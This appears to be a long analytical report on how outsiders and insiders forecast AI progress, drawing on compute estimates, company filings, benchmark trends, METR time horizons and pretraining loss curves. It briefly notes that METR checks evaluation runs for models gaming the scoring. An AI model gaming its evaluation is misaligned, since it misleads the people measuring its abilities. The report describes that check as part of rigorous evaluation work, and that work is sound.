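Even with a perfect list of data centres, an outsider could not work out how much computing power OpenAI or Anthropic has, because both companies rent nearly all of theirs and often keep secret which buildings they use and how much of each. To estimate a company's total, Epoch AI has to combine what it can see with disclosures and leaks.

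OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that these figures mean IT power. It allows for rounding, assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and adds up their performance in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same work. This gives 1.74 million for the end of 2025. Dividing the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

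For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had to estimate this figure, much as an outsider would, and it had a motive to make Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI widens its error range. Satellite evidence gives the figure some support. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s by then, and that a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also used held about 200,000 more.

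Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Company | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
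| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

Google and Meta have the widest intervals because outsiders can't tell how they divide their chips between frontier AI, cloud customers and products such as advertising. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest, probably because it has built its own data centres and Elon Musk posts about them.

### Checking the estimates

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave outsiders official accounts to compare with their estimates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's expense was $8.945 billion for the first half of the year. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter.

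This allows a rough check of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents in the table. A cost of $3.3 billion a quarter is a little over $13 billion a year, or about $1.30 per hour for each H100-equivalent. For 2024, Epoch AI had assumed that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50, with a median of $1.95. At $1.95 an hour, $13 billion would pay for only about 780,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. So either Anthropic's price had fallen by about a third or Epoch AI's estimate was too high. A lower price is quite plausible, since Anthropic uses many of Amazon's and Google's own chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. Epoch AI had already noticed that Anthropic seemed to have about 75% of OpenAI's computing power while spending only 42% as much on cloud services, and suggested cheaper chips as one explanation. The filing makes the low half of the interval look more likely than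 before, but it isn't conclusive.

Estimates of past spending were more accurate. Before the filing, Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 compute costs at $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's 2023 spending at $433 million. Two years of fourfold annual growth would bring that to $6.9 billion. The growth rate is rounded and covers a longer period, so this shows only that the $6.8 billion estimate was about right.

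Outsiders knew much less about Anthropic's future computing power. In June, while the draft filing was still confidential, Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, tried to reconstruct it from public records. His first-quarter revenue figure, from press reports, was within 3% of the official one. He also included a contract under which Anthropic would reportedly pay xAI $1.25 billion a month, which was public because SpaceX had to disclose it in its own filing. At the start, he lists two other big computing deals, a commitment of over $100 billion to Amazon and a chip lease of about $36 billion. In October, Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion, with 70% of that amount impossible to cancel, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic may have signed some of these deals after June. Still, insiders who knew about them could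 estimate the company's 2028 computing power much better than an outsider using Smalera's records could.

Official figures can leave it unclear whether a forecast was right. Before the public filing, SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's finances from its products and types of customer, and expected a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026), the company had an operating loss of $567 million. But Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion, or a profit of about $1.8 billion. Adjusted figures leave out costs such as paying staff in shares, so whether SemiAnalysis was right depends on which measure of profit it meant.

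OpenAI's leaked accounts provide another check. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Those payments roughly match the $16.3 billion of cloud spending that Epoch AI used. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI also rented from other suppliers and some of the money it paid Microsoft may have been for other things.

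Quarterly spending by the big cloud companies is easier to predict. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion of capital spending for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A forecast of no change from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been 10% too low. These companies report every quarter and the quarter was already under way, so the result is weak evidence of how well anyone can predict spending several years ahead.

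In 2022, outsiders had much less data on chips and buildings than they do today. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, examined a tournament from that year in which superforecasters predicted how much the most expensive training run would cost by the end of 2024. Their median forecast was $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Some teams expected little growth, arguing that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. With today's data, they could have seen the spending on the next generation of models.

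### What the traces leave out

A company's total computing power sets only a very loose upper limit on the size of a training run. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and half for serving customers. Half of its fleet at the end of that year, running for 100 days at 25% of its 8-bit peak, would perform about 3.7 × 10^27 operations, more than seven times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI almost certainly trained nothing of that size, because most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a tenth of the research half went to one model, the run would be about the size of the worked example.

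The split also changes. OpenAI used a larger share of its computing power for research in 2024 than in 2025, and a company short of capacity has to choose between serving customers and developing its next model. Staff know about the choice when the company makes it, while outsiders may learn of it from leaked accounts a year later, if at all.

Spending figures have a similar weakness. Anthropic's costs for computing power and infrastructure rose 77%, from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third. *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, reports that the third-quarter figure included $5 billion of short-term commitments at prices well above those in Anthropic's long-term contracts. Anthropic's computing power therefore probably grew by much less than its spending, and much of the extra capacity may have gone to customers.

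Better methods are even harder to see from outside. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess that they account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, with more computing power and data making up the rest. An older Epoch AI range, which Hadshar quotes, has methods improving by between 1.6 and 4.5 times a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that would make methods responsible for roughly a quarter to a half of the combined growth. Nobody has measured the share well, but even at the low end, an outsider who only counts chips will miss a good deal of the progress. Counting chips also misses gains in how efficiently models run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6 times. OpenAI's published record of its pretraining loss shows gains from better methods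 more directly, but outsiders can see it only because OpenAI chose to release it.

Finally, the traces don't show what a large run was for. The same 3.5 × 10^26 operations could go into a flagship language model, a video generator or a large unreleased model used only to train cheaper ones. Even after a model is released, the size of its training run can be hard to work out. Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese company MiniMax spent between $5 million and $51 million on the final training run for its video model Hailuo 02.

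Job advertisements offer a few hints about what a company plans to do, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* links to a daily archive of job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic. A burst of robotics hiring, for example, would suggest that a company plans to work on robots, but an outsider would still have to guess how much computing power the new team will get.

### Could anyone hide a large project?

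The best reason to expect a large project to come to light is its size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for electrical power every ten months since mid-2024. A site that breaks the record needs as much electricity as a city. It also needs many builders, suppliers and lenders, any of whom may have to disclose something. The xAI contract became public through the supplier's accounts while Anthropic's accounts were still confidential. In June 2026, Epoch AI was confident enough in its coverage to predict in *Largest AI Data Center* that no site would be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee until the second half of 2027.

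Outsiders can also measure sites in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2. A secret Chinese project larger than any in America would have to obtain enough chips as well as hide its buildings from satellites. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China is short of. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

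But a company with a large fleet of chips doesn't need a secret building to hide a training run. The 100,000-chip run in the worked example would take up less than 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that fleet is more than 900,000 H100-equivalents wide, which is more than nine times the size of the run. A thermal camera on a drone can show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

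Someone without such a fleet could use several smaller sites. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI prioritises large sites and admits that data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power that it doesn't know about. The worked example needs 145 megawatts of IT power, so two sites of 73 megawatts each would be enough. Training one model across two sites is harder because the connection between them is slower than those inside a building, but someone who valued secrecy might accept the delay. A single site of the standard Amazon type can also hold tens of thousands of chips without visible cooling fans.

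The case for detection is convincing for a new site of record size, at least over the year or two it takes to build. It is weak for a large training run on chips a company already has, which is the kind of secret that matters most for forecasting the next model. A project of any given size also gets easier to hide as the industry grows. If the record for computing power at a single site keeps doubling every seven months, today's largest site will have less than a tenth of the record in two years.

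## Projecting capabilities from published test results

Most people who forecast AI care more about what models can do than about the chips and money used to build them. The usual way to predict capabilities from public information is to plot the best published test results against their dates, fit a line or a curve, and extend it. This requires only a spreadsheet, but it is hard to choose what to plot and how much of the past to fit.

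### Extending a time horizon

The time horizon suits this method because its logarithm has risen in nearly a straight line since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares exponential growth with linear growth and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. For models released up to March 2025, the exponential fits much better than either. Growth may eventually level off, but METR sees no sign of it yet. Until growth slows, small differences in the data will lead to very different estimates of the ceiling in an S-shaped curve.

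To produce each point on the chart, METR gives the model tools, adjusts the setup on a small practice set, and runs the model six times on every task in the main set. People and software then check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. This takes at least one to two weeks, so outsiders who wait for METR's figure start a little further behind insiders.

The horizon also averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for models. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

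Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's figures, the best models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. The chart probably overstates progress in those 21 months compared with what came later.

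### Why one benchmark looks slow, then sudden

A score on a single benchmark can't grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100%. It usually follows an S-shaped curve, which a standard model from educational testing describes:

*p* = σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*))

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function from the time-horizon formula. Suppose that *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and *θ* rises by 2 units a year.

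| Year | Ability | Score | Gain over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 10 points |

Ability grows at a constant rate in this example. But someone who extends the first year's gain of 10 points will predict a score of 22% for the second year, when the actual score will be 50%. Someone who extends the third year's gain will predict 126% for the fourth.

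Forecasters can correct for the curve in test scores by extending the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of correct answers, because the log-odds rise in a straight line whenever ability does. This method works badly when scores are very low, when an early warning would be most useful. On a test of 100 questions, going from two correct answers to three raises the log-odds by 0.42. If the log-odds rise by 2 a year, that one answer represents two and a half months of progress, as much as Buck's guess at the insiders' lead.

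Forecasters also have to allow for guessing and for faulty questions. On an exam with four options per question, guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that scores 34% has covered only 12% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. If some of the official answers are wrong, the ceiling is below 100%, and the curve flattens sooner than the formula predicts.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

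Epoch AI avoids the ceiling of any single benchmark by combining many. It assigns every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best reproduce the published scores. Once models master one benchmark, harder ones can still separate them, and the overlap between benchmarks places old and new models on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, and on this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

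A forecaster takes the highest score achieved by each date and fits a trend to those scores. Epoch AI did this with data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, which left only 17 data points. A single straight line fitted them fairly well, but two lines that met on 8 April 2024 fitted better. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

Seventeen data points are too few to settle whether progress sped up. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. The scores are uncertain too. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at the end of 2025, scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 15.5 points a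 year, that interval is equivalent to more than five months of progress. Outsiders' uncertainty about a public model's capabilities could therefore be larger than the progress made during an insider's typical head start.

Models with similar overall scores can also differ by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but was three points behind Fable in software engineering. A forecaster interested in AI that can build better AI would probably care more about the software engineering score.

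Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to claims of acceleration on any such scale. Saying that progress has doubled requires a measure on which a point always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. This is a good objection to "AI is improving twice as fast", but a much weaker one to a forecast that the index will reach 170 by a certain date, since that forecast is about the index itself. The objection applies again when someone wants to know what a model with a score of 170 could do.

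### Which curve predicts best

Almost any flexible curve will fit past results, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, on data not used to fit them. The researchers fitted each curve to the early results only, predicted all the later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. Their main test was the average error over the next six months. They tried the curves on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

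On the first three measures, progress had sped up. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, did best across these measures. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. This matters a great deal for long forecasts, because a straight line and a hyperbola can agree for six months and then diverge widely.

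The winning curve is also hard to use in advance. Nobody outside OpenAI could have drawn a trend line for reasoning models before the first ones came out in September 2024. OpenAI staff could at least have expected to need one, since an early version of the method existed by November 2023.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not how companies have trained them to work. The WeirdML results also go back only about a year before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. Still, the three measures on which progress did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models by trial and reward. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

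### How soon could a forecaster have known?

In April 2024, forecasters could not have seen from the index that progress was speeding up. Epoch AI's later reconstruction shows that the best score had risen only from 125.8 to 127.3 in the nearly 13 months since GPT-4's release. Anyone who fitted a trend to only the most recent year would have predicted a plateau.

The first clear evidence came with the reasoning models. Extending the old slope of 8.3 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in April 2024, gives 131 for September 2024. The better of OpenAI's two new models that month scored 136, but the bottom of its interval was also 131, so it could just about have been on the old trend. The full o1, released in December, scored 142, with an interval from 140 to 144, which was too high to fit the old trend's 133.

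By the end of 2024, outsiders knew that models had either made a single jump or started to improve faster, but they could not yet tell which. The two possibilities lead to very different forecasts. The table extends both slopes from o1's score.

| Model | Released | Old slope | New slope | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | April 2025 | 145.0 | 147.4 | 146.8 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 146.3 | 149.7 | 148.8 |
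| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 147.6 | 152.1 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 150.0 | 156.5 | 154.0 |

GPT-5 landed almost exactly halfway between the two projections. The first new model whose whole interval was above the old slope was o3-pro, released nearly six months after o1 and 14 months after the date Epoch AI eventually chose for the break. The bottom of its interval was less than a point above the old slope, and the interval for GPT-5 Pro, released in October, included the old slope again. Gemini 3 Pro was clearer evidence of a break, because the bottom of its interval was about a point and a half above the old slope. This comparison makes the break look easier to detect than it was, because it ignores the uncertainty in o1's score and uses some benchmark results that were not available at the time.

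The estimated break date, April 2024, may not be the month in which something changed inside the companies. Epoch AI's interval for the date ends in August 2024, a few weeks before the first reasoning model came out. But its method requires the two trend lines to meet, so if scores jumped in September, the estimated break would fall before the jump.

People who followed time horizons noticed a change at about the same time. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He read this as progress perhaps 50% faster than before, though he had thought a larger speedup was possible. He had seen a reasonable case for eight-hour horizons by then, and GPT-5's was between two and four hours.

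When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The change came from the new tasks rather than from a new model. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in kind from the old ones.

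In 2026 forecasters again had to work out whether they were seeing a jump or a new slope, this time because of Claude Mythos. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in several ways, with and without the unreleased ones. The data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR could therefore be right that the jump does not explain all of the change, but the acceleration could still be smaller than its factor of about 1.9.

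### METR's November 2026 update

By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues needed new tasks to measure the best public models. Their doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours come from those tasks. METR had warned since May that its old set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. With so few long tasks left unsolved, the old set couldn't be used to measure how much better the next model was.

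Long tasks are expensive to time. To have two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates instead, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

Cotra doubts that the concept of a time horizon will hold up if horizons grow much longer. Several people can't sensibly split the work of debugging one failed test, but they can usually divide up a month-long project. If a year-long project consists of one-week tasks, a model that can reliably do one-week tasks might be able to complete the project, given good enough management. Its horizon would then go from a week to a year with very little improvement in the model. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, but it might work for a surprising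 amount of software.

METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations for its researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from so few tasks and such coarse grades, even though choosing what to study is the kind of skill that would let AI take over more of AI research.

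### What a wrong slope costs

Suppose that time horizons double every 3.6 months and a forecaster uses the older figure of seven months. The forecast falls further behind the longer it runs:

| Months ahead | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Forecast too low by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
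| 12 | 3.3 times | 10 times | 3.1 times |
| 24 | 11 times | 102 times | 9.4 times |

At the faster pace, a lead of 2.5 months amounts to a factor of 1.6, however long the forecast period. Using the wrong slope produces an error larger than that factor after about five months, and about twice as large after a year.

An insider can make the same mistake. One who knows exactly what public models will be able to do in 2.5 months, but extends the old slope for the remaining 9.5 months, would forecast that horizons grow 4.1-fold over the year. An outsider would forecast 3.3-fold growth with the old slope and tenfold growth, the correct figure, with the right one, so almost all of the insider's error comes from the slope.

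A seven-month doubling time was a poor choice by 2026, though, and a careful outsider would not have used it. The figures METR published that January implied three different doubling times, depending on where the fit began. The fit from 2019 gives 3.6-fold growth over a year, the fit from 2023 (a doubling time of 131 days) gives 6.9-fold, and the fit from 2024 (89 days) gives 17-fold. If the true growth for the year was tenfold, or a doubling every 3.6 months, the 2023 fit was too low by a factor of 1.5 and the 2024 fit was too high by a factor of 1.7. Each error is about as large as the insiders' 2.5-month lead. A forecaster using the 131-day doubling time would take about 15 months to fall behind by the equivalent of that lead.

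*METR Time Horizons*, an outsider's post about the January figures, correctly estimated current growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of companies' computing power and could no longer grow faster than the total. As of November 2026, METR's figures showed no slowdown. The companies' staff knew how much of their computing power already went to reinforcement learning, so they were better placed to predict when the slowdown would come.

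A forecast can get the growth rate right and still be wrong because its starting point is wrong. After METR's uncertain 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. Reaching 100 hours by then would require doubling about every three and a half months, which is almost exactly the pace METR later reported. But on that path, the best models would have reached about 77 hours by 20 November, nearly three times METR's best figure for a public model on the new tasks. That gap is larger than the difference a 2.5-month lead would make.

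For forecasts of a few months, knowing about unreleased models helps more than fitting a better trend. At around a year, it helps about as much as choosing the better of two reasonable fits to public data. Beyond that, the slope of the trend matters most, and private information helps mainly if it concerns the slope. In the METR chart that dprkay redrew, two of Anthropic's unreleased models scored only 1.6 or 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress. An outsider who saw those scores early would have learned very little about 2028. But the unreleased models together were the evidence against a one-off jump at Mythos, which does matter for forecasting 2028.

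### Where the method breaks down

Extending a trend assumes that next year's results will come about in the same way as last year's. More spending per task can break this assumption. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer. With ten independent attempts, the model will solve the problem 89% of the time, at up to ten times the cost, even though it has not improved. Reasoning models also use more computing when they work through a problem at greater length, and Epoch AI lists this as one of several changes that arrived together around 2024 and are hard to separate. Its index records many models at their highest effort settings. If part of the recent slope came from raising spending per task tenfold, the trend will continue only if companies and customers are willing to raise it tenfold again. WeirdML allows only five attempts, so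 it may better reflect progress without this extra spending, though its problems are unusual in other ways.

Gaps in the published results cause a different kind of error. METR releases horizons only for public models and doesn't promise to cover all of them. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, so a trend through the published points could have missed the best model at the time. For unreleased models, outsiders may get only the evaluators' conclusions. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check which one METR chose or try another.

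Finally, a model can score well and still be of limited use at work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people timed for the human baseline had no background in them, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project would often be faster. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks the result. According to Naam, the gap between horizons extrapolated from public tests and those that companies measure on their own work is also growing. This is harder for forecasters to correct for than a constant gap, which they could adjust for by dividing by the same factor each time.

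In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly level at the top of the index, yet Fable scored 17 points higher on the work tasks. Someone who predicted the index perfectly would have had no reason to expect that difference.

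A more direct approach is to measure how much a model helps people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models came out about four months apart, and at METR's latest pace, time horizons grow a little more than twofold in that time. On this task at least, usefulness seems to have grown nearly as fast as the horizon. But the study was a small pilot, and models already do best on tasks like this one, where the result is easy to check by timing the program.

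## Forecasting from a company's own measurements

Outsiders have to extend trends from existing models, while a company can train a series of small models, measure how they improve with size, and predict how well a much larger one will perform before paying to train it. The company can also measure how much its researchers use AI and count the experiments they run. OpenAI published data of both kinds in the second half of 2026, so outsiders can now see some of the measurements its staff had been using.

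### Predicting a large model from small ones

Companies are best at predicting pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) predicts unseen text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. Given the words "I really like", for example, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next, "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A model that always gave the right token a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. Researchers also call this cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

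Among models built in the same way, loss falls with training compute along a power law:

L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss equals a when C is 1, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. The table uses made-up values (a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5) and measures compute in multiples of the smallest run.

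| Compute | Loss | Fall from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.50 | |
| 10 | 1.29 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Each fall in loss is about 79% of the one before. A company that had trained only the three smallest models could calculate this ratio from their losses and predict the losses of the other two. The three small runs would need 111 units of compute, about 1% of the largest run's compute. But the measurements have to be precise. If the second model's loss came out 0.01 too high, the prediction for the largest model would be nearly 0.06 too low, so a careful company trains more than three small models.

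Outsiders know the formula and can fit it to models they train themselves. But a, b and c depend on the training text and methods, which the companies keep secret.

### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

OpenAI described the best-known example in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. It did this by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve. The run lasted perhaps three or four months, and OpenAI released the model seven months after it ended, so the company's staff had a good estimate of the loss ten or eleven months before the public could use GPT-4.

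OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. The average of −log(pass rate) followed a power law in compute, which OpenAI fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

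This method works only if the small models solve a problem at least occasionally. If they never do, their measured pass rate is zero, which has no finite logarithm, so forecasters cannot fit a curve to it. The abilities that matter most in forecasting the frontier are often ones that no small model has.

Even a clear trend in small models can mislead. A test called Hindsight Neglect checks whether a model can tell a good bet from a lucky one. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right. OpenAI cited this as an ability that was still hard to predict. The GPT-4 Technical Report also gives no advance prediction for the bar exam, where GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test-takers. That score got far more attention than the model's loss.

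A fitted curve also applies only to models built in the same way. A better method changes a, b or c. Insiders can then train small models with the new method, fit a second curve, and check whether the method's advantage grows or shrinks with model size, which is evidence about the future pace of progress. But they can do this only for methods someone has already thought of, and a forecast for 2028 has to allow for methods nobody has tried.

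### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All 13 models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which was not in their training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

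These differences are small, but they add up over a long text. A fall of 0.156 in loss raises the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the right token by 17%, and a fall of 0.022 raises it by about 2%. On METR's two lines, loss fell by roughly 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

A company that kept its methods the same and increased its compute by a constant factor each year would see the opposite, because each tenfold increase would produce a smaller fall than the last, as in the table. So if the measurements are right, OpenAI must have raised its training compute unusually fast, improved its methods or data, or both.

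Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct its measurements for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, for a total loss of 125, and another splits it into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 0.6, for a total loss of 120. The second model predicts the passage better but has the higher loss per token. An uncorrected change in 2024 could have hidden some of the earlier progress, in which case the true speed-up would be less than sevenfold, but it could not have caused a break in 2026.

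The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, because companies now train their models more heavily on code and OpenAI measured loss on code. OpenAI also admits that the sample was small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against Ord's suspicion. He measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his main finding was about the same whichever set he used. But these were other companies' models, and OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply than those companies did.

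On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss curve, which also falls over time.

### What outsiders had believed about pretraining

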